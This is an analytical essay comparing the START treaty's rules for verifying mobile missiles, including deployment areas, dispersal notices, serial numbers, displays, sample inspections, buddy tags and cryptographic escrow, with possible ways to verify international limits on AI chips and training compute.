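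| Monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft | 16 | 125,000 clusters at the threshold |

Miotti and colleagues proposed the cluster ban in the table, which would prohibit any cluster above 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Aguirre would set the limit ten times higher, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

A 20% counting error might be acceptable under a high national ceiling, since START's allowance for spare missiles and launchers left a margin of about a quarter. But each side declared its spares and could check where the other stored them. A hidden reserve of chips would be more worrying because the other side could not watch for signs that its owner was preparing to use it.

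The same error would defeat a strict limit on training. Miotti and Aguirre would both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. Two million H100s working together at 40% of their rated speed could reach that limit in about 15 days. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a lower limit of 10²⁴, which the same chips could reach in about 21 minutes. Chips scattered over many sites would take longer, but even a tenth of them could reach the lower limit within hours.

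Even with much better records, many chips would remain untracked. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China that would track 98.5% of chips. The untracked 1.5% of today's stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁷ calculations in a little over three months.

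An error in the starting stock loses importance faster for chips than for missiles. In the earlier example of 300 declared missiles and 60 new ones over five years, a 10% error in the starting stock equalled two and a half years' output, and the missiles could have lasted for decades. Epoch estimates that an Nvidia chip is likely to last three to six years. If the world kept adding 10 million H100-equivalents a year, and monitors counted them to within 1%, the error after five years would be at most 2.5 million out of 70 million ever made, or 3.6%. By then, many of the hidden chips would have failed or become too slow to be worth running.

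A treaty that froze the total number of chips would lose most of this benefit. Factories would make only replacements, so hidden chips would remain a large share of the total until they wore out, and a state could make them last longer by storing some unused. The agreements most concerned with stopping AI development would therefore need the most accurate initial declaration of existing chips.

Delay makes that declaration harder. If analysts are right about TSMC's expansion, average packaging capacity will be about 60% higher in 2026 than in 2025. If compute production rises in proportion, the world will add about 16 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a 10% error in estimating the total stock will grow from 2 million to about 3.6 million. Governments could limit this error by collecting production records before they agree on a ceiling, as American inspectors could keep a tally at Votkinsk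 before START's formal count began.

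## Area limits, movement notices and the right to disperse

A factory count gives the number of missiles a state has built. To check that number years later, inspectors have to find the missiles again, and a mobile launcher could be anywhere its crew can drive. START therefore confined mobile launchers to small, declared areas in ordinary times, so that the other side could count them, but let them leave almost without restriction in a crisis. Articles VI, XIII and XIV of the treaty together set out these rules.

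### Launchers at home

Article VI, in the text published by NTI, let a state base its deployed road-mobile launchers only in restricted areas. Each area could cover no more than 5 square kilometres and hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. It also could not have garage space for more launchers than the state had declared there. A tenth garage in an area with nine declared launchers would violate this limit, and a satellite could detect it.

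Every restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area of no more than 125,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England. Crews could drive launchers out of their restricted areas and around the deployment area on what the treaty called routine movements, and Article VI did not limit how many launchers could be out at once. The treaty's ban on concealment did not apply in deployment areas, so crews could park launchers under trees and camouflage nets. Inspectors had no general right to look for launchers there. They checked declared numbers at "facilities", and the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* lists restricted areas, but not deployment areas, as facilities.

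In practice, the restricted areas were far smaller than the treaty allowed. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, counted 360 Russian SS-25s at ten bases. The bases had 40 restricted areas, each holding nine launchers and averaging 0.275 square kilometres. The whole force at home therefore fitted into about 11 square kilometres, whereas ten deployment areas of the maximum size would cover 1.25 million, more than 100,000 times as much.

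A base's boundaries determined where inspectors could go. In May 1996 the United States and the four states that had taken over Soviet obligations agreed to redraw the boundary of the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a base for road-mobile missiles. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)*, inspectors could no longer enter the parts left outside the new boundary unless those parts belonged to another inspection site. The map attached to the agreement is classified, so only the governments knew the layout.

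Missile trains had rail garrisons instead of restricted areas. Each side could have up to seven garrisons, each with at most five parking sites and two rail entrances. No track inside a garrison could be more than 20 kilometres from an entrance, and each shelter could hold only one train. These rules limited the places inside a garrison where a train could be hard to find. The United States had questions about rail spurs missing from the site diagram of the garrison at Bershet'. The State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* record that the United States dropped these questions after reaching an understanding about the spurs.

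### Terms for leaving

The treaty allowed launchers to leave their assigned areas for routine movements, relocations and exercises, and during crises. The *Protocol on Notifications*, signed with the treaty, set out what the owner had to report each time.

| Reason for leaving | Where launchers could go | Limits | When the other side heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement, road | Inside the deployment area | None on numbers | No notice |
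| Routine movement, rail | Outside the garrison | Half of all deployed rail launchers at once | 24 hours before departure and within 24 hours of return |
| Relocation | To another declared place | 25 days; 15% of road launchers or five, whichever was greater (20% or five for rail) | 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours of arrival |
| Exercise dispersal | Road launchers stayed inside the deployment area | 30 days; twice in any two calendar years | Within 18 hours of the start and 8 hours of the end |
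| Operational dispersal | Anywhere in the country | None | Within 18 hours of the start, with reasons |

The limits on relocation stopped a state from keeping much of its force away from home while claiming to be moving it. With 360 launchers, Russia could relocate up to 54 at once. The allowance of five mattered only for a force of 33 or fewer launchers.

Relocation notices gave an attacker limited help. Before departure, the owner reported the number of launchers, the starting point, the destination and the date, but not the route. When road launchers travelled outside their deployment area, the owner also had to report their position at least once every four days of the journey, but could submit those positions after the launchers arrived. The final notice included each missile's unique identifier, a serial mark. With this information, the other side could confirm that the right missile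 had reached the right place, but only after it was too late to attack it in transit.

Even routine movements of rail launchers required advance notice, probably because the launchers were not confined to a deployment area and could use the whole national rail network.

An exercise dispersal let crews practise leaving their bases in large numbers. While it lasted, the other side could not choose the bases involved for data inspections or ask to see their launchers in the open. Two 30-day exercises in two years would close a base to these checks about 8% of the time. A state could not begin an exercise at a base that the other side had already chosen for inspection, so it could not use an exercise to empty the base before inspectors arrived. When the exercise ended, the state reported how many launchers had not returned, and inspectors could visit to check.

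### The attack arithmetic

The value of letting launchers leave depends on how many weapons an attacker would need to destroy them:

weapons needed = area where a launcher could be ÷ area that one weapon can destroy

With the 5-kilometre damage radius assumed earlier, an attacker who does not know where the launchers are would need about 1,600 weapons to cover a full deployment area.

That assumption favours the attacker. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* used a 1969 US Defense Intelligence Agency handbook, which defined the damage needed as "transporter overturned and missile crushed", and put the damage radius at 2,875 metres for a 100-kiloton warhead exploding at the best height. One warhead then covers about 26 square kilometres. A deployment area would take about 4,800 warheads if the circles did not overlap, but they must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the minimum to about 5,800.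 START allowed each side 4,900 warheads on all its deployed long-range missiles, so an attacker could have fired every one of them at a single deployment area and still left gaps.

An attacker would need fewer warheads if they were larger. In the Council's figures for steel-framed shelters, a 475-kiloton warhead has nearly twice the damage radius of a 100-kiloton one. If the same ratio holds for launchers, the larger warhead's damage radius against them is about 5.4 kilometres, close to the original assumption. The attacker would still need more than 1,300 of these warheads, and the Council's figures imply that the United States had only about 440.

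Launchers are much easier to destroy at home than when dispersed. A single 100-kiloton warhead could overturn every unsheltered launcher in a restricted area, because it covers about five times the maximum size of such an area. Earth-covered garages would reduce the damage radius to about 500 metres, but that would still cover nearly three times the area of the average Russian garrison. The Council's model attack assigned two warheads to each garrison, or 80 warheads for 360 launchers. Once dispersed, the 36 launchers of an average base could be anywhere in an area that 4,800 warheads, or more than 130 per launcher, would not completely cover.

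Dispersal takes time, though. The figures in the table are for a launcher that starts from the middle of a deployment area and can travel in any direction at 20 kilometres an hour, the speed the Council used. Limiting the launcher to real roads would reduce the area to search.

| Time since leaving | Farthest distance | Area where it could be | 100-kiloton warheads needed, before overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
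| 30 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 13 |
| 2 hours | 40 km | about 5,000 sq km | about 190 |
| 5 hours | 100 km | about 31,400 sq km | about 1,200 |
| 10 hours | 200 km | the whole deployment area | about 4,800 |

A state had up to 18 hours after a dispersal began to report it, and by then its launchers could have reached any part of the deployment area. A rule requiring 18 hours' notice before departure would have given an attacker time to strike the launchers in their garages.

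An attacker might try to find the launchers instead of covering the whole area. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* suggests that past exercises could reveal favourite routes and refuelling points, and that radio traffic could give away a position. SS-25s left in groups of three with support vehicles, and these groups would be obvious in a sharp satellite image. But the information goes out of date quickly. The Council estimated that a warhead would have to explode within about 15 minutes of the sighting. A launcher driving straight out of the damage circle at 20 kilometres an hour would be clear in under nine minutes. The US Defense Department called the SS-25 "inherently survivable" in 1988, and the Council left dispersed launchers out of its model attack.

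The treaty did not require a state to use this protection. A force that stayed in its garages to save money, as most of Russia's did by the late 1990s, would need enough warning of an attack to get away.

### What a state could suspend in a crisis

Article XIV did not limit how many operational dispersals a state could conduct, how long they could last or how many launchers could take part. The rule also covered submarines and bombers. The parties agreed separately that a state would conduct an operational dispersal only in a crisis, when it thought its forces might not otherwise survive, and that such dispersals would be rare. Each state judged for itself whether there was a crisis.

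During the dispersal, the state could suspend inspections, most notices, the display of launchers in the open and the scheduled destruction of its own weapons. A separate 1988 agreement still required it to announce missile test flights, presumably because an unannounced launch in a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

The owner had to resume reporting within three days of the notice that the dispersal was over. It could send either a complete update of its declared data, with notices of any movements still under way, or every notice it had held back. The other side could inspect again after four days, and within 30 days it could request two open displays beyond its yearly quota. By the end of the dispersal, road launchers had to be back in their deployment areas or in relocation, but they did not all have to be in their garages.

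A dishonest state would have gained little by declaring a false crisis to hide a build-up. Loading its spare launchers would have added at most 272 warheads, and making more missiles would have been harder to conceal. Article XIV let a state suspend inspections but did not mention continuous monitoring, which the treaty names separately elsewhere, so the monitors at Votkinsk could apparently have gone on counting missiles. Sending hundreds of heavy vehicles into the forest would also have been expensive and easy for satellites to notice, and it might have frightened the state's rival into dispersing too.

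### Data centres cannot leave

Negotiators could write similar area limits for compute. A treaty might allow at most 10,000 chips at each site and require every site to lie inside a declared zone. A state with a million chips would then need at least 100 sites. Lowering the cap to 1,000 chips would raise the minimum to 1,000 sites, so an attacker would need ten times as many strikes and inspectors would have ten times as many places to visit.

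The sites would have to be far enough apart that one weapon could not destroy two. According to the Council's figures, a 100-kiloton warhead severely damages a light steel-framed building about 2 kilometres away, so data centres of similar strength would need to be at least 4 kilometres apart. The restricted areas at Teykovo were 15 to 25 kilometres apart. Much smaller gaps would be enough against conventional missiles.

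A cap on the compute at each site limits the damage from one strike, much as the limit of ten launchers in each restricted area did. But launchers could leave their restricted area when war seemed near, whereas data centres can't move and are no harder to find in a crisis. The cap therefore only increases the number of targets. That may be enough if the attacker has few weapons that can reach the sites, but the state can't gain further protection by dispersing its compute when it is warned of an attack.

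A state might declare the zone without giving the addresses inside it. This would hide the sites at first, but data centres don't move, so an adversary that thoroughly searched 1% of the zone each month would cover all of it in just over eight years. A launcher could evade that search by driving into the part already searched. Inspectors checking the cap would also learn the address of every site they visited.

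Zones would let inspectors prove some violations without counting chips. Under START, a road launcher outside its deployment area was a violation unless it was relocating or part of an operational dispersal. Likewise, a large data centre outside every declared zone would be a violation. But an attacker could also concentrate its search on the zones. A state that wanted survivability would therefore prefer the whole country to be one zone, which would leave the rule with almost no effect.

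### What could move

Chips in storage are easy to move. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so a truck with a 20-tonne load could carry about 1,200 chips. A state with 50,000 chips in reserve could move them all out of their depots in about 40 trucks, far fewer than the number of vehicles in Russia's SS-25 force.

START's rules for spare missiles would suit such a reserve. A spare in transit had to arrive within 30 days, and its owner had to report the move within 48 hours of completing it, giving the starting point, the destination and the missile's unique identifier. A treaty could treat stored chips the same way. Inspectors would count them at declared depots in ordinary times, and in a crisis the state could scatter them and delay the reports.

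A missile under a camouflage net still deters an attack because its crew can fire it at short notice, whereas a chip in a truck does no work until someone connects it to power, cooling and a network. A scattered reserve of chips would help a state rebuild after losing its data centres, perhaps over days or weeks, but would not keep its AI systems running during an attack.

Data centres built into shipping containers are more like mobile launchers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so a unit with 1,000 chips would need about 1 megawatt. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the unit would use about 6,000 litres of fuel a day. It would also give off about a megawatt of heat, which might show up in infrared images. An SS-25 crew could fire from unprepared ground if the terrain allowed, but a computing unit could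 not run for long without fuel deliveries or a grid connection.

A state could prepare more connection points than it has units. With 20 units and 200 points, an attacker that did not know which points were in use would need 200 strikes to be sure of destroying 20,000 chips. Inspectors could count the units at a few depots in peacetime without knowing where they would go in a crisis, much as they counted launchers in restricted areas. But the connection points are fixed, so an adversary could map them in advance and watch for heat and power use. The units might also be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, depending on the network links between them.

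This arrangement would protect only a small part of a large state's compute. If the state had a million chips, the 20 units would hold 2% of them. A government might accept that if, after an attack, it needed only enough compute to run its military and emergency services.

### Would suspending reports protect compute?

Suspending reports would do little to protect ordinary data centres, because the other side would already have their addresses. It could hide where a mobile reserve had gone and which sites had taken over military work. It would also let a state send foreign inspectors home and disconnect monitoring equipment that it feared an enemy could use for sabotage. These benefits are real, but much smaller than what a launcher gains by leaving its garage.

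The risk of breakout depends on what the treaty limits. Under a ceiling on the total number of chips, a suspension might be tolerable, because the state would still need to obtain extra chips. If monitors stayed at the packaging plants, as they could apparently have stayed at Votkinsk, they would keep counting new ones. Chips hidden before the crisis would remain hidden, but the suspension would not add to their number.

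A limit on training would be much easier to break. The two million H100s in the earlier example could reach the lowest proposed limit on a single run, 10²⁴ calculations, in about 21 minutes. If a treaty copied START's 18-hour notice period, the chips could perform about 50 times that many calculations before the state had to report that a crisis had begun.

The effects would also be harder to reverse. Inspectors can count launchers again after they return and discover any extra ones. But a state could train a new model while compute reporting is suspended, then copy it and hide it on ordinary storage drives. The chips may all be in place when reporting resumes.

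A false alarm would also be easier to raise. Governments had to send vehicles onto the roads in view of satellites to disperse missiles, but they could suspend compute reports just by sending a message, and their data centres would look the same from above. A treaty could make suspension more disruptive by requiring the state to shut down its largest sites until reporting resumed, which satellites could check by measuring the sites' heat. Most governments would dislike this, because those sites would also be running services for businesses and the public.

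If a treaty has no right of suspension, a government that feared an attack might expel the inspectors anyway, and it would then have to break the treaty or withdraw from it. START required six months' notice of withdrawal, which is too long to be much use in a crisis that lasts a week. A legal right to suspend reporting temporarily could preserve an agreement through a crisis that would otherwise end it.

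Negotiators could instead limit how much compute goes unmonitored and for how long, so that the unmonitored chips could not complete a prohibited training run before the suspension ended. If runs were capped at 10²⁷ calculations, the highest limit proposed, a 30-day suspension could cover about 975,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Under the lowest proposed limit, it could cover only about 975, too few for a useful reserve. If the suspension can last indefinitely, as under Article XIV, any number of chips could eventually complete a prohibited run. A right to suspend reporting on compute would therefore have to end on a fixed date and cover only a declared reserve. Renewals would also need limits, or a state could run several suspensions back to back.

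The reserve could also keep sealed records of its activity and hand them over within three days of the end of the crisis, as START required for suspended notices. Because a state might destroy the records and blame the crisis, the treaty could count any chip without a record as having run at full speed throughout, much as START counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile. For 50,000 H100s over 30 days, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is within the higher training limit but nearly 130 times the lower one.

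## Serial numbers, displays and sample inspections

Under START, each side gave the other a list of its mobile missiles by serial number and let it check small parts of the list at short notice. Neither side ever had to show all its mobile missiles at once. The owner could not tell which base inspectors would choose next, so a false entry for any base risked being caught.

### The list

The list was part of a database attached to the treaty. The *Protocol on Notifications* required each side to report the serial number and location of every mobile ICBM within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The reported location was a restricted area, a rail garrison or another declared facility, never a position on a patrol route. Each side then sent a full update every six months and, between updates, reported any change within five days. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had to report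 roughly where and when it happened, presumably so that a state could not take missiles off the list by calling them lost.

The serial number was the treaty's unique identifier. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* describes it as a non-repeating production number that the owner applied with its own technology. Missiles that existed when the two sides signed the treaty carried it on the launch canister. Missiles that left the plant later carried one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner had to report which numbers belonged together. Inspectors normally read only the number on the canister, because they could not open it. When the owner took a missile out of its canister for destruction, inspectors could also check the number on the first stage.

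A plain number is easy to copy. Suppose a state built a secret missile and gave its canister the number of a declared one. If inspectors read that number at a base where the database did not list it, they would have proof of a violation. If the state kept both missiles at the listed base, the count there would be one too high, so it would have to hide one whenever inspectors came, just as it would have to hide a missile with no number. The identifiers could not stop a state from hiding a missile, but they made it hard to claim that missiles seen at two different bases were the same declared missile.

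New START extended the system by requiring each side to put an identifier on all its missiles, missile launchers and bombers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

### The right to hide and the duty to display

Article IX of START, in the text published by NTI, barred each side from using concealment to defeat the other's satellites. It exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

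The exception did not cover test ranges, where neither side was allowed to hide its missiles and launchers, or which missile went with which launcher. A state could therefore conceal where its launchers were, but the other side had a chance to learn what they looked like.

Because of the exception, satellite images of a base might show only closed roofs. Under Article XII, the other side could request a display at one or more restricted areas of a single base. Within 12 hours of the request, the owner had to open the garage roofs and leave the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The display lasted until 18 hours after the request, so satellites had at least six hours to photograph it. The launchers based in the chosen areas could make up no more than a tenth of the owner's road-mobile force.

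Each side could make seven requests a year, but these also had to cover missile trains and bombers, and neither side could choose the same road-mobile base more than twice. Russia had 360 launchers at ten bases, so an average base held 36, or a tenth of the force. If the United States had used all seven requests on different road-mobile bases, it could have seen up to 252 launchers in a year, or 70% of the force.

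A display revealed little that would help an attacker, because it showed a tenth of the force for a few hours at a location the other side already knew. The remaining launchers could stay under cover.

A display could expose an extra launcher still in its garage, but it could not confirm the size of the whole force. The owner had to show only the launchers in the chosen areas and did not have to recall any that were out on routine movements. It also had up to 12 hours to send a surplus launcher away, enough to drive 240 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, although a satellite might detect it leaving.

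### Counting at the bases

The US government's commentary, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains that on-site inspectors could require launchers to return to base. Between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit the other's declared facilities to check the initial data, with up to ten inspections under way at once. On these first visits, inspectors could enter every restricted area at a road-mobile base. In later years, they checked the updated data under a quota of 15 inspections that also covered suspect sites, and could enter only one restricted area and the maintenance facility on each visit.

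A later inspection of a road-mobile base went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors landed and named the base. An hour after the time set for naming it, the host had to stop moving out anything large enough to be or to hold a missile or launcher.
2. At the base, an escort told them how many missiles and launchers were there and gave them a map showing where.
3. The team leader chose a restricted area. The host had to get the inspectors there within five hours, or eight if it was 100 kilometres or more from the maintenance facility.
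4. All the base's launchers had to return to their restricted areas within 24 hours of the naming of the base, unless they were in maintenance, moving to another base or unable to travel. If a launcher was stuck, the host had to give its coordinates or take inspectors to it.
5. The inspectors counted the launchers and missiles in the chosen area and read the serial numbers. They had 24 hours, and another eight if the escort agreed.

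The inspectors told the host which base they wanted to inspect only after landing, and which restricted area only after reaching the base. Launchers in the other areas had to stay there for another six hours, so the host could not immediately move a surplus launcher between areas.

Inspectors had wider access after an exercise dispersal, because launchers returning from the field could have mixed with undeclared ones. They could visit up to 40% of the bases that had taken part, or four if all ten Russian bases had taken part. At each base they could enter every restricted area, and the launchers present plus those still away could not exceed the declared number. A state could suspend base inspections in a crisis but, according to the commentary at FAS, not the monitoring of missile plants.

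These procedures checked the declared launchers well, but an undeclared one did not have to come home.

### What a sample can prove

A side that inspects only some of the other's sites can calculate its chance of finding a violation. If there are N sites, k of them are in breach, and inspectors visit n at random, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every site the inspectors visit is clean. With 50 sites, 5 in breach and 10 inspections, it is the same as the chance that all five bad sites are among the 40 that nobody visits:

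(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) = about 0.31

The inspectors therefore have about a 69% chance of catching at least one violation. If the violations continue and the inspectors draw a new sample the following year, the chance over two years rises to about 90%.

| Sites | In breach | Inspected | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 5 | 18 | 90% |
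| 50 | 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 65% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 10% |

The chance that sample inspections find a breach depends mostly on the share of sites in breach and very little on the total number of sites. If a tenth of the sites are in breach, ten inspections work almost as well for 500 sites as for 50. Sampling is therefore a good check against widespread violations, but it works badly against a state that keeps a small reserve at one or two sites.

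The formula assumes that inspectors can choose any site and will recognise any violation there. START's inspectors had less freedom. If they had used three of their 15 yearly inspections on Russia's 40 restricted areas, and four of those areas each held an extra launcher, the chance of finding one would have been about 28%, and lower if the crews kept the extra launchers in the forest. However, real inspectors can use satellite images or intercepted messages to decide where to look, instead of choosing at random.

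In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) estimated the chance of finding hidden missiles by searching the forest itself, which START did not allow. They assumed that a state had hidden 100 illegal missiles in a deployment area, that each inspection covered 1% of the area, and that inspectors had a 20% chance of finding any missile in the part they searched. Four inspections a year would give an 80% chance of discovering the violation within two years. With ten hidden missiles, by the same method, the chance falls to about 15%.

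### Tags instead of totals

An inspector who finds a missile in the forest also needs to know whether it is one of those the treaty permits. Fetter and Garwin proposed issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed missiles. This turns a limit on the number of missiles into a ban on untagged ones, so a single untagged missile proves a violation even if nobody knows the total.

START's serial numbers partly served this purpose, but the state that owned the missiles applied them. Fetter and Garwin wanted tags that a state could not copy or move to another weapon. They suggested glue containing trace elements, an ultrasound record of how the tag and its glue had set, or a secret cryptographic key inside a shielded microchip. They acknowledged that a state could still hide untagged missiles until war was close, while its crews trained openly on the tagged ones. Checking tags at repair plants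 and test ranges would make this harder, because the state would need a second, secret system to maintain the hidden missiles.

Militaries have reasons to dislike a foreign device on their missiles, since it might interfere with a missile or help an enemy target it. Inspectors who saw the same tag repeatedly could also track one missile through its life, and might learn how often it needed repair. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, therefore designed a tag that stays beside the missile. In *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, Jordan described this "buddy tag" as a battery-powered box that would probably be about the size of a briefcase when finished.

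Suppose a treaty allows a state 300 missiles and the state receives 300 tags. It can distribute its missiles among its bases however it likes, as long as each missile has a tag nearby. When inspectors name a base, nobody there may move a missile or a tag until the inspectors arrive. If they find ten missiles and nine tags, the state is in breach. It cannot borrow a tenth tag from another base, because each tag contains a motion sensor and a clock and would record the journey. The inspectors don't need to know how many missiles are at any other base. The tags can stay in a shielded storeroom, since only the number of missiles and the number of tags at the base have to match.

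The sensor has to detect a very slow, careful attempt to move the tag but not react to a missile truck driving past. Jordan reported that it could detect an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity. Her team drove a 27-tonne lorry over a speed bump just over a metre away, and ran a locomotive past at about 70 kilometres an hour less than four metres away. In both cases the software could distinguish the disturbance from a real attempt to move the tag.

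The design stops tags from reaching the base, but surplus missiles could still leave between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. Satellites or monitors at the gate have to detect any such removals.

Interest in the idea revived when governments began to consider limits on all warheads, including those in storage. *Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) reported a working version from Princeton University and Sandia. According to Princeton Engineering (2020), researchers later tested a motion sensor beside Princeton's short commuter railway because two of its carriages weigh about as much as a missile launcher. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes that version, which used accelerometers free of export controls. This would presumably make it easier for both sides to buy and examine the parts. The buddy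 tag remains a prototype, and no treaty has used it.

### Sealed declarations

Buddy tags hide how many items are at each base, but inspectors still need to know where the bases are. The parties to START exchanged those locations. A state that depends on concealment would want to keep the locations secret until an inspector had a reason to visit.

Fetter and Garwin imagined a trusted judge who held the full list and answered only yes or no when asked whether a given weapon was allowed in a given zone. They noted that cryptography could replace the judge. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) presents a way to do this, using North Korea as its example. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would serve as a target list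 if the talks failed.

Their method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, or find a second text that gives the same string. If a state publishes the hash of a declaration today and the declaration itself next year, anyone can check that the state has not changed a word.

A single hash would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore divide the declaration into separate entries and arrange their hashes in a tree:

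1. They lay a grid over the country, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. For North Korea this gives 151,200 points, each with its own entry.
2. Each entry gives the facility and what it holds, or records that there is nothing there. The state hashes every entry.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until one hash remains at the top.
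4. It publishes only the top hash, which could be 256 bits long, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

To open one entry, the state reveals its text and the neighbouring hash at each level. For North Korea the tree has 18 levels, so the proof needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Inspectors use these to recalculate the hashes up to the top of the tree. If the top hash matches the published one, the entry was in the original declaration. They learn nothing about the other 151,199 points.

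Each entry must also contain a long random number. Without it, an adversary could guess likely entries for all 151,200 points, hash them and see which ones matched. The inspecting side supplies a second random number, which proves that the state did not prepare the declaration before receiving that number.

If American intelligence suspects a site, the United States can name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the entry lists the site, the declaration has passed a test and inspectors can visit later. If the entry is blank, North Korea has to let inspectors in to show that nothing forbidden is happening. North Korea doesn't know which sites the United States has already found, so it risks being caught if it leaves any out.

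The escrow proves that a declaration has not changed, but not that the declaration was true. North Korea could seal a false inventory or omit a site that nobody suspects. The entries also go out of date when weapons move, so Philippe and colleagues combine the escrow with a promise not to move them. A state with mobile missiles would have to list the missiles' home bases in the sealed declaration rather than their current positions, or produce a new declaration after every move.

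Fewer than one grid point in 700 would hold a site, so an inspector who picked points at random would nearly always open a blank. To make sampling practical, the state could also seal a numbered list of its sites, from 1 to 150 for example, and let inspectors draw numbers from it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a state show that hidden data obeys a rule without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies this technique to warhead records. A state might use it to prove that all its sealed inventories total less than a ceiling.

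### A register of chips

An agreement on compute could use a list much like START's. When an AI chip left the packaging plant, it would receive an entry giving its serial number, model, responsible state and declared site. Owners would report transfers, failures and destruction. If a state with a million chips replaced a quarter of them each year, it would retire nearly 700 a day on average. Computers could easily record these changes, but inspectors could check only a small sample of them.

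A chip's identifier could be stronger than a number on a missile canister. The chip can hold a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages, while the register holds a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and only the chip with the right key can sign it correctly. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, some versions of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they also protect customers against hackers.

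But under a treaty, inspectors would use the key to check on the chip's owner, which might be a government with its own chip laboratories. A government that extracted the key could put it in another device to make one chip look like two, or to make a missing chip appear present. The rival government would also have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't kept copies of the key or built in a hidden way to control the chip. The Chinese government would be slow to trust an identity system inside an American chip, as American officials would be with one inside a Huawei chip.

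### Location by signal delay

A register also needs a way to check that chips are where it lists them. Remote checks could reveal some smuggled chips without a site visit.

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit to 150 kilometres, so that would be the more cautious limit for a treaty.

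This imprecision suits a state that wants to hide its sites, because the other side could confirm that a chip was in the right country without learning which town it was in. If the signal travels through fibre, a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip inside a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres. The circle's area is about 125,700 square kilometres, almost exactly START's maximum for a deployment area. If the signal travels at the speed of radio, the area is more than twice as large.

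The reply's network address might reveal more about a chip's location than the delay does. The owner could pass all replies through a relay, but this would add to the delay and widen the circle in which the chip could be, perhaps until it crossed a border. Governments would probably refuse to connect chips in military sites to a foreign server. A chip in a box can't reply either, so the register would have to treat chips that don't reply as missing until inspectors had seen them.

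In the United States, interest in location checks comes from export controls. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of enactment, and would make exporters report diverted chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Both were designed for American companies and officials to trace American chips. A treaty would need a system that the other side could check for itself and that still worked when the chips' owner tried to defeat it.

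### Sampling data centres

A state with dispersed compute could seal the addresses of its data centres and reveal only those that inspectors drew. Suppose it has a million chips and secretly doubles the number of chips at 2% of its declared sites, which adds 20,000. The table compares 100 sites of 10,000 chips each with 1,000 sites of 1,000 chips each.

| | 100 large sites | 1,000 small sites |
|---|---|---|
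| Sites in breach | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of catching one with 15 inspections | 28% | 26% |
| Inspections needed for a 90% chance | 69 | 108 |
| Share of addresses those inspections reveal | 69% | about 11% |

With ten times as many sites, inspectors need only about 1.6 times as many inspections for the same confidence, and the state reveals a much smaller share of its addresses. If declared sites are the only concern, sampling suits dispersed compute quite well.

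The advantage shrinks with time because data centres don't move. If inspectors drew a new random 108 sites each year, they would have visited about 68% of the thousand after ten years. To limit the loss, a treaty could allow fewer inspections, which would lower the chance of detection, or let the state close old sites and seal new ones as it replaced its chips.

The calculation also assumes that the state has to spread its extra chips proportionally across the sites. If it could put all 20,000 in one of the thousand sites, 108 inspections would have only an 11% chance of finding them. But growing from 1,000 chips to 21,000 would increase that site's power demand by about 20 megawatts, which satellites or electricity records might reveal.

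Buddy tags could let a state rearrange its compute without reporting every change. The owner might receive one tag for every permitted block of 1,000 chips, and a tag would have to be present wherever inspectors found a block. A million chips would need a thousand tags. Engineers would first have to test whether the tags' motion sensors worked beside fans and pumps that run all day, since the published tests used passing vehicles.

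### Inside the building

Inspectors who only count chips can choose server racks at random and compare the chips with the register without touching the software. START offers some ways to limit what else they learn. An escort chose the place from which inspectors read a missile's serial number. According to FAS, the host could also examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything that could do more than the inspection required.

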